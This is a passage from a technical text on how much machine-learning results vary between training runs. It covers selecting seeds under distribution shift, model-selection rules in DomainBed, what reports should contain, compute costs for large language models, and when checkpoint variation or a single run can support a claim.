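If runs differ under shift, someone who needs one good model can reasonably argue for training ten and deploying the best, since a user never sees the average run. Le and Cao reject this argument for certified robustness. They object that it turns the seed into a setting tuned after validation, and that a large gain from a new seed gives little confidence that the model has learned the structure of the problem. The first objection applies when researchers use the same data to choose a model and to report its performance, and they can answer it by testing on fresh data.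 The second matters for claims about a training method, but much less to someone who has tested the chosen model thoroughly on the data it will process.

How much selection helps depends on the data used to choose. If scores roughly follow a bell curve,

expected gain in the true shifted score = ρ × m × σ

Here σ is the true spread under shift, m is the number of standard deviations given in the table above, and ρ is the correlation between the score used to choose a run and the true shifted score.

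In-distribution scores often have a correlation ρ near zero with scores on shifted data. In Jordan's experiment, validation accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation on sketches, so |ρ| was below 0.1 and choosing the best of ten runs would gain less than 0.04 points. The gain can also be negative, as with the speech model whose best seed on familiar recordings was the worst on new ones. A moderate correlation gives a somewhat larger gain, roughly 0.4 points from ten runs for the BiT models on ObjectNet, where ρ is about 0.47 and the spread is 0.5 points.

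**Held-out data from the shifted source** are much more useful. Suppose an engineer trains ten ResNet-50 models, tests them on 500 pixelated images, and picks the one that scores highest. The models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points and the test-set noise is at most about 1.8, so observed scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 and ρ is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. The chosen model's true score will be about 3.0 points above average. This gain applies only to pixelation, since runs that do well under one shift often have no advantage under another.

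Choosing a run by its score on the final test set biases the result upward if the researcher also reports that score. In the same example, the chosen run would score about 4.6 points above average on the 500 images, and 1.6 of those points would be luck. Scoring the chosen run on a second set of images would remove that bias.

### Three selection rules in DomainBed

The same choice arises when researchers search for good settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) built the DomainBed benchmark to compare fourteen training methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains images from several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers held out one environment for testing, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They applied three rules for choosing among the 20.

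The table shows accuracy in percent for ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data. TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. In Colored MNIST, the color of a digit predicts its label, but the relation changes between environments.

| Data used for choosing | Average of seven datasets | TerraIncognita | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
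| Validation images from the training environments | 66.6 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Validation images from the test environment | 68.7 | 53.0 | 57.8 |

With the first rule, the best of the other methods beat ordinary training by only 0.9 points on average. Switching ordinary training from the first rule to the third raised its score by 2.1 points, so a paper that used different rules for its own method and the baseline could report an improvement where there was none. The choice of rule can also determine whether a method seems to work. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for patterns that hold in every training environment, beat ordinary training on Colored MNIST by 0.5 points with the first rule and by 9.9 with the third.

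Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to benchmark methods meant for unseen environments. They recommend that researchers label such results clearly and limit access to the test environment. In their own experiments, they checked each combination of settings against the test environment only once, at the end of training. They also selected models using 20% of the test environment's images and scored them on the other 80%, so luck with particular images doesn't explain the gain. A hospital with labeled scans from its new scanner could legitimately use this rule for that scanner, but a researcher couldn't use it to support a claim that a method works on scanners nobody has tested. Information about the test environments can also leak in earlier, for instance if researchers set the search ranges after seeing results on them.

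Selecting the best run is legitimate when the selection rule is part of the training procedure and the researcher scores the chosen model on fresh data. The researcher should also fix the number of candidates in advance and run a comparable search for the baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method for generalizing to unseen environments incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

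### The spread of a procedure that includes selection

If an engineer always trains ten models and deploys one, a single run of the full procedure consists of all ten trainings and the choice. Its spread can be smaller than the spread between individual models:

spread after selection = σ × √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v)

Here v is the variance of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, v is 0.34. In the pixelated example, selection reduces the spread from 2.4 to 1.8 points. If ρ is zero, as it may be when the engineer chooses a run using familiar data, the spread stays at 2.4 points.

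The direct way to estimate this spread is to repeat the whole study. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, and trained 58,000 models in total. Their "±" values are standard errors from the three repetitions, so the standard deviations are 1.7 times as large. For ordinary training on TerraIncognita, the standard deviation was 3.1 points with the first rule and 0.5 with the oracle. This fits the idea that choosing models using informative data makes results more stable, but three repetitions are weak evidence, and the spread didn't shrink this way on the other datasets. No method improved on ordinary training by a statistically significant amount, but three repetitions can't show that the fourteen methods are equally good.

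An engineer who chooses only among seeds can save runs by dividing an existing collection into groups, such as fifty runs into ten groups of five. Applying the selection rule to each group and testing the ten winners on fresh data gives ten independent results, whose standard deviation estimates the spread. The sample size is then ten, not fifty. Manual tuning is harder to include in this estimate. Bouthillier and colleagues count it as a source of variation like any automatic search, but researchers can't repeat their intuitive choices by changing a seed.

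### What a report should contain

A useful report on behavior under shift contains:

- the score of every run, with its in-distribution and shifted scores side by side
- the number of runs started, including any that failed or that the researcher left out, and why
- what changed between runs and what they shared
- the mean with its confidence interval, and separately the standard deviation between runs
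- a low quantile if there are enough runs, or otherwise the worst score
- how the researcher chose settings and models, on which data and from how many candidates

For the invented procedure, a researcher could write: "We trained five models with different initial weights and data orders, and excluded none. Accuracy under shift averaged 66% (95% confidence interval 55 to 77). The standard deviation between runs was 8.9 points, and the lowest score was 52%." The table of each run's in-distribution and shifted scores belongs next to this text, because without it readers can't see that the run with the best in-distribution score did worst under shift.

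Picard asks authors to report the minimum and maximum as well as the mean and standard deviation. Readers need the number of runs to interpret these extremes, since the worst of 100 runs will usually be lower than the worst of five. Krishnamachari also expects authors to state the seeds and hardware, and to tune baselines the same way as the new method.

### Interquartile means and performance profiles

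Listing every score becomes impractical with dozens of tasks. For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all runs and averages the rest. A few extreme scores affect it less than they affect the mean, and it has narrower confidence intervals than the median. But it can hide failures. If eight runs score 40, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82 and 83, their mean is 75.4 and their interquartile mean is 80. The interquartile mean would still be 80 if the run that scored 78 had also failed.

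They therefore combine it with a *performance profile*, a curve that shows the share of runs scoring above each possible threshold:

profile at τ = (number of runs with a score above τ)/(number of runs)

With several tasks, the profile averages these shares over the tasks. For the eight runs, it is 88% at a threshold of 70 and 38% at 80. It stays at 88% from 40 to just below 78, which shows that only one run failed. An engineer can read any quantile off the curve. Agarwal and colleagues also ask authors to publish all individual runs so that others can calculate different summaries.

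Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that separate profiles for every task and algorithm are too laborious to read. They prefer the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores. They trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, and the standard deviation would have been misleading for many of these tasks. On one, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed with scores near zero, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean didn't extend that low. For example, if 30% of runs score 0 and the rest score 800, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so the range starts at 193. The percentile range would reveal the failures, but it needs many runs.

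### Reporting in practice

The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, includes a question on error bars. Under its guidelines, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should state what varied, how they calculated the error bars and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. The guidelines don't require authors to list individual scores or count failed runs.

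Authors can also answer "no", as in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), which explains that it reports the average and best result of three seeds for each method, but no error bars. Readers can only guess the spread from the gap between the average and the best result.

Surveys suggest that incomplete reporting is common, although they cover different fields and can't show a trend:

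- Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that *Show Your Work* examined, 10% gave a distribution of scores and 10% the number of trials in the search for settings.
- *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) discusses four earlier studies of one industrial inspection task, and none showed results from several runs.
- *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found some measure of spread in 32 of 83 relevant studies.

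Documentation for released models contains even less. Choi and colleagues checked the model cards that developers publish to describe their fine-tuned language models. In a sample of 198 cards meant to show typical practice, 73% gave evaluation scores, but only three cards gave results from more than one training run. None of the 98 cards for the most widely used models gave results from multiple runs. In each group, only one card disclosed that the developers had chosen the released model from several seeds, and none gave a failure rate.

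## Compute cost and models too large to retrain

In the earlier calculations, a rough average typically required five runs, a comparison required 29 runs of each method, and a bound on the worst 5% required 59 runs. An engineer can train a small classifier 59 times overnight, but most developers of large language models can afford only one full run.

### What the runs cost

*Signal and Noise* reports 23,000 GPU-hours on H100 graphics processors for 20 language models with about 1 billion parameters, or 1,150 GPU-hours per run. The table uses assumed values of $2 per GPU-hour, 10 GPU-hours for a small fine-tune and, purely for illustration, $100 million for a frontier run. Its figure for a 32-billion-parameter model is a rough estimate based on OLMo 2 32B, an open model that took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, some 1,200 times as many as one of the 1-billion-parameter runs.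 At the same efficiency, that is about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

| Training run | One run | 5 runs | 29 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune | $20 | $100 | $580 | $1,180 |
| 1 billion parameters | $2,300 | $11,500 | $67,000 | $136,000 |
| 32 billion parameters | $2.7 million | $14 million | $80 million | $160 million |
| Frontier model | $100 million | $500 million | $2.9 billion | $5.9 billion |

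Comparing two methods doubles the figures for 29 runs. Repeating a hyperparameter search for every run multiplies the compute again. Bouthillier and colleagues cut their compute by a factor of 51 by sharing one search across runs.

Time can be a tighter limit than money. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens (words or word pieces) in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. One run took almost three days on 16 A100 processors, or 1,136 GPU-hours, so 59 runs in a row would take nearly six months on the same processors.

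Researchers can therefore meet all three requirements with fine-tuned models, and a well-funded laboratory can meet them for models with 1 billion parameters. No laboratory is likely to train a frontier model 59 times to measure how often training fails.

### Dividing a budget between runs and test examples

Testing also costs money. *Signal and Noise* used 94,000 GPU-hours to collect about 200 million answers from several hundred models. That is 1.7 GPU-seconds per answer, or about a tenth of a cent at $2 per GPU-hour. Collecting and labeling shifted data can cost far more, since someone has to photograph night scenes or pay a radiologist to read scans.

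Suppose R runs share one set of n labeled examples. The variance of the estimated average is then approximately

σ²/R + ω²/n

Here σ is the between-run spread and ω measures how much the examples differ in difficulty. The formula leaves out each run's test-set noise, which is usually small.

If a run costs C dollars, one more dollar buys 1/C of a run and reduces the variance by about σ²/(R²C). If a labeled example costs c dollars, a dollar spent on examples reduces the variance by about ω²/(n²c). At the best division the two reductions are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. This gives

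n/R = (ω/σ) × √(C/c)

The best number of examples per run therefore rises with the compute each run requires and falls as the runs differ more. It doesn't depend on the total budget.

The invented procedure from earlier has an average accuracy of 90%, a spread of 2 points, and an ω of about 20 points. If a run costs $2,300 and a labeled example costs $1, the formula gives 10 × 48 = 480 examples per run. The table shows several ways to spend $25,000, with test-set noise included.

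| Runs | Labeled examples | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,700 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 13,500 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 4,300 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.79 |

An engineer can decide whether to buy more runs or more examples by dividing each one's contribution to the variance by the money already spent on it. Five runs contribute 0.80 to the variance and cost $11,500, while the examples contribute 0.03 and cost $13,500. The next dollar therefore reduces the variance about 30 times as much if spent on runs rather than examples.

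If the runs hardly differ, it is better to use fewer runs and more examples. With a spread of 0.2 points between runs, three runs and 18,100 examples give a standard error of 0.21 points, while nine runs and 4,300 examples give 0.33. A researcher who divides the budget using the spread on familiar data may therefore plan far too few runs for a shifted test. A small pilot on the shifted data helps avoid this.

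Comparing two methods on the same examples takes fewer examples per run, since much of the variation in example difficulty cancels. The formula doesn't apply to rare failures. Bounding the worst 5% of runs takes 59 runs, even with unlimited test data.

Larger benchmarks also brought limited gains in *Signal and Noise*. Its signal-to-noise ratio divides the spread of scores among different models by the variation between late checkpoints of one model. Most benchmarks improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some gained little beyond that. More questions can't average out real changes in the model, and one automatically generated benchmark with more than 30,000 questions still varied more between checkpoints than a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a school science test.

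A less variable training procedure needs fewer runs. In one comparison in Verma's (2026) *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, storing weights in a 4-bit format instead of a 16-bit one cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, reducing the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. But the number format is part of the training procedure, so those 7 seeds would support a claim only about 4-bit training.

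### Repeating only the end of training

The usual way to save compute is to keep one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which can still reveal large differences between runs. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this with their 35-billion-parameter Greek model, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds.

Repeating only the fine-tuning doesn't capture the differences between pretraining runs. In the jailbreak experiment of Chang and colleagues, the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variation in failure rates and the safety-training seed for 19%. Repeating only the safety training would have captured 19/51 of the variance that arises with fixed data, or 61% of the standard deviation. In Yang and Park's randomly chosen models, the figure was about half. This omission doesn't matter to a company that will always start from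 the same released model.

An engineer can also branch from a checkpoint saved near the end of pretraining, finishing the run several times with new data orders. Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered the learning rate only during the last tenth of training, and the start of that phase would be a natural place to branch. Ten full runs of their 3-billion-parameter model would take 11,360 GPU-hours, while one full run and nine branches from that point would take about 2,160.

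The branches share their initial weights and the first nine-tenths of the data order, so comparing them cannot reveal any lasting effect of either. Fehlauer and colleagues give a reason to expect such effects, as their language models with different seeds became much less alike between steps 256 and 2,000 of more than 100,000 training steps. The branches start long after that period. If the model learned a shortcut during the shared early part of training, all ten branches may use it, and their close agreement would be misleading.

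Runs branched from a late checkpoint are more informative about behavior that depends on recent training examples. In fairness experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, models with different training histories reached similar scores after about one pass through the same data. For such a score, repeating only the end of training could reproduce most of the spread across full training runs. The engineer would first have to show on a smaller model that the score behaves this way.

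Rerunning the same seed is the weakest substitute for running several seeds. Li, Fan and Li (2026), in *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, compared training algorithms on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and considered it computationally impractical to repeat every setting with multiple seeds. They reran four settings with the same nominal seed, and the losses differed by up to 0.0029. They say this doesn't test robustness to the seed. It shows how closely their software and hardware repeat a result, which helps find faults in the setup but doesn't help plan the number of seeds.

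### Smaller models and extrapolation

Researchers often compare methods on small models and assume that the ranking will hold for large ones. *Signal and Noise* tested this with 25 pretraining datasets, checking whether models with 150 million parameters ranked each pair of datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion. The rankings agreed for 89% of pairs on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but for 51%, about chance level, on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

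The small models could hardly solve the mathematics problems, so their scores were mostly noise. When the study instead measured the probability the models assigned to the text of the correct answer, agreement on Minerva MATH rose to 90%. A smoother score can therefore replace many runs, but it would not reveal a model that has learned the answer and fails to write it in the required form, as some of the Greek models did.

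Extrapolation can also work well for the average loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* trained models of four sizes and fitted a curve to their losses to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. Repeating this with three seeds changed the estimate by at most 0.02. Two of the study's training methods had estimated limits of 3.43 and 3.34, so seed noise of that size would not reverse their order. More seeds would not test whether the assumed shape of the curve is right.

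Both studies extrapolate averages or rankings. The spread between runs is harder to extrapolate, because five runs per size may be too few to reveal even a halving or doubling from one size to the next. Rare failures are harder still. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a group of failing runs appeared at some model sizes but not others, and a smooth curve through the averages would have hidden it.

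Small models are more useful for finding which stress tests give different results across runs. If ten small models differ by 40 points on sentences with subject and object swapped, that test is worth running at full size. Even if they all agree, the large model's score might still depend on its seed.

### Variation between checkpoints

Every large training run leaves a series of checkpoints, and testing them requires no further training. *Signal and Noise* proposes using the variation in scores among the last few as a proxy for the variation between seeds. To check this, it trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more among late checkpoints also tended to vary more between seeds, with R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

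Verma rejects using checkpoint variation to choose the number of seeds, because it measures how much one run fluctuates and not how far apart independent runs end up. This objection is compatible with a high correlation between checkpoint and seed variation across benchmarks. The correlation shows that checkpoints can identify the noisy benchmarks, but it would be just as high if seeds varied twice as much as checkpoints on every benchmark. A researcher who assumed the two were equal would then plan a quarter of the runs needed. Part of the correlation may also come from test size, since scores on a short test fluctuate more between checkpoints and between seeds.

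An engineer could calibrate the proxy by measuring both kinds of variation on a smaller model and applying their ratio to the large one. This assumes the ratio stays the same as models grow, but *Signal and Noise* measured variation across seeds at only one model size.

The number of checkpoints also affects how accurate the estimated standard deviation is. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints usually gave a standard deviation within 20% of the value from 30. But the study drew the 20 from the same 30, which made much of this agreement inevitable. Even with 20 independent values, the estimate would fall within 20% of the true standard deviation only about 78% of the time, and neighboring checkpoints from one run aren't independent.

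Under distribution shift, variation among one run's checkpoints can fail completely as a proxy for variation among seeds. Many of Qin and colleagues' question-formation models settled at 0% or 100% accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. The checkpoints of such a run hardly vary, although another seed might give the opposite result. Checkpoints are a better guide to variation among seeds when a model keeps switching between solutions.

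Yamaguchi and colleagues provide a partial check on real benchmarks in their study of pre-pretraining, a short warm-up on artificial sequences such as nested brackets before a model sees ordinary text. They called a gain stable if its average over the second half of training exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints. A run can be lucky at every checkpoint and pass this test, so they repeated one comparison at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. The gains kept their sign in all four categories of ordinary tasks. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect moved from −0.3 to +0.9 points. The BLiMP effect had already varied between checkpoints. In six of 12 combinations of model size and data, its sign at the final checkpoint was the opposite of its checkpoint average, which never happened with the average effect on ordinary tasks.

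### Pooled variances and public collections

A laboratory that trains many related models can add a second seed to each of several experiments and pool the variances:

s² = Σ(nᵢ − 1)sᵢ² / Σ(nᵢ − 1)

where experiment i has nᵢ runs and a variance of sᵢ². One pair of runs says almost nothing about the spread, since the 95% upper limit for the standard deviation is 32 times the estimate. Ten pooled pairs lower that limit to 1.75 times the estimate, and the ten extra runs also make each experiment's own average more precise.

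Pooling hides differences in spread, as it would for ResNet-50 and BiT on pixelated images. It is safest with results from the same stress test and similar models, after plotting the difference within each pair. A single pair that differs far more than the rest may indicate an unstable procedure.

Researchers can avoid the cost of training by using public collections of repeated runs. Besides the 25 MultiBERTs, these include the 50 PolyPythias models of van der Wal and colleagues, which have 14 to 410 million parameters. *Signal and Noise* also released its 20 models with about 1 billion parameters. Running a new stress test on ten of these models, with 2,000 questions each, would take roughly 9 GPU-hours at the study's average rate, or about $19.

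Collections like these are well suited to testing whether a stress test separates runs that look alike on ordinary data. They can't show how much runs would vary under a different training procedure. A test may also be so hard that all models of this size score near chance, in which case their similar scores aren't evidence about larger models. The measured spread also depends on what the collection varied. The 20 models from *Signal and Noise* form two groups, one with different initial weights and one with different data orders, so neither group shows the full spread from changing both.

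### Does the spread shrink with scale?

If larger models varied less between training runs, an engineer could treat the spread among small models as a cautious upper limit for a large one. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is mixed on whether larger models do vary less.

The clearest evidence that differences between seeds shrink as models get larger comes from Fehlauer and colleagues. They compared five seeds at each PolyPythias size and found that the larger models became more alike late in training, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been before training. The pattern was broadly similar when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but on rare words models could end up less alike than at the start. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, and both outlying runs that van der Wal and colleagues found were of that size.

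Across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Allen-Zhu found differences of 2 to 4 points in benchmark accuracy, so seeds still mattered at that size. But the gap between the best and worst of eight runs is typically 2.8 standard deviations, so these differences suggest a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.4 points. On a 1,000-question test with accuracy near 50%, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points, so some of the variation may be test-set noise. This would fit the relative stability of HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions and at most 0.5 points of such noise.

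Two studies of pre-pretraining seem to disagree about whether its effects are stable across random seeds. At 3 billion parameters, the gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured on ordinary tasks kept their sign across three seeds. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) also used three seeds, but trained models with 253 to 884 million parameters in six languages and measured how much training text pre-pretraining saved. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of language, artificial language for pre-pretraining, and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Pre-pretraining helped with every seed in 20 combinations and hurt with every seed in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped or hurt depended on the seed.

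If the warm-up had no effect and the sign of each result were random, about 36 of the 48 combinations would have mixed results across seeds, and about 6 would show consistent gains. The 20 consistent gains suggest that the warm-up helps on average in some settings, especially in English, where seven of eight combinations improved with every seed. Still, a single run would often have given the wrong answer for a particular setting. Within the range of sizes studied, the larger models were about as unstable as the smaller ones.

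Model size may not explain the difference between the two studies either. Yamaguchi and colleagues used 32 times as much training text, in batches 32 times as large, and larger batches make each training update less random. They also repeated only one combination of size and data with new seeds. Isolating the effect of scale would require training several model sizes with many seeds each, under otherwise matched conditions.

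In 2024, Madaan and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this kind of noise by comparing a single model's benchmark score with the variation across ten seeds, according to *Signal and Noise*. *Signal and Noise* itself measured variation between checkpoints, partly because training multiple seeds is too expensive for large models, and included models of up to 32 billion parameters. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the standard deviation between late checkpoints fell from 15% of the score at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.4% at 32 billion. On MMLU it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% at four increasing sizes, with no clear trend. These percentages can fall just because scores rise, since a 1-point fluctuation is 10% of a score of 10 but only 1.25% of a score of 80. They also come from checkpoints of one run per size, so they don't measure variation between seeds.

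There is much less evidence for shift metrics. Ginjala and colleagues found about half the spread in their 8-billion-parameter speech model, but they used only three seeds. BiT varied less than the smaller ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs and more on photographs with altered contrast, though the two models also differed in their pretraining. These results don't justify assuming that a large model's behavior under shift is stable.

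### When one run is enough

Verma defends reporting a single run if its uncertainty can be bounded using data from that run. In speculative decoding, a small program drafts several words and a large model checks them together, accepting some. Verma measured how many drafted words the model accepted at a time. The result varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and by only 1.6 percentage points across the settings that control how random the output is. Verma took the larger of the uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the variation across settings, and reported the result to within about 2 points without running a second seed.

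This is sound for a claim about the finished system, just as testing on hundreds of scans is sound for a claim about a hospital's model. Repeated timing can likewise support a claim about speed. The calculation covers only prompts and settings like those tested, so a shift to another language or to longer documents would need its own measurement.

The same reasoning fails for claims about a training method. Every result from a single run contains the same run effect a₁, so no amount of test data can separate a₁ from the method's average μ. A bootstrap over a million examples would give a very narrow interval around μ + a₁ but would not show how far that value is from μ. Verma therefore does not include a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning among the claims that one seed can support.

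A single training run provides even less support for a claim that training is stable, since stability means that results vary little from run to run. The sample standard deviation can't be computed from one run because its formula divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero.

Verma had made this mistake earlier, concluding from one seed that the 4-bit format trained models as good as those from the 16-bit format. That claim did not hold up when Verma later checked past results against the number of seeds they required, and the book retracts it. Another result failed to repeat because a software library had changed between runs. Recording the versions of the model, libraries and evaluation code lets researchers tell such a change from an unlucky seed.

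A developer with one frontier model can still use related experiments to estimate the spread between training runs, then judge whether the observed gain is large by comparison. If the estimated standard deviation is 1 point, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 2.8 points about 5% of the time. A 10-point gain would then be convincing unless the true spread is several times larger than the estimate, but a 2-point gain would be unconvincing however many test questions the developer used.
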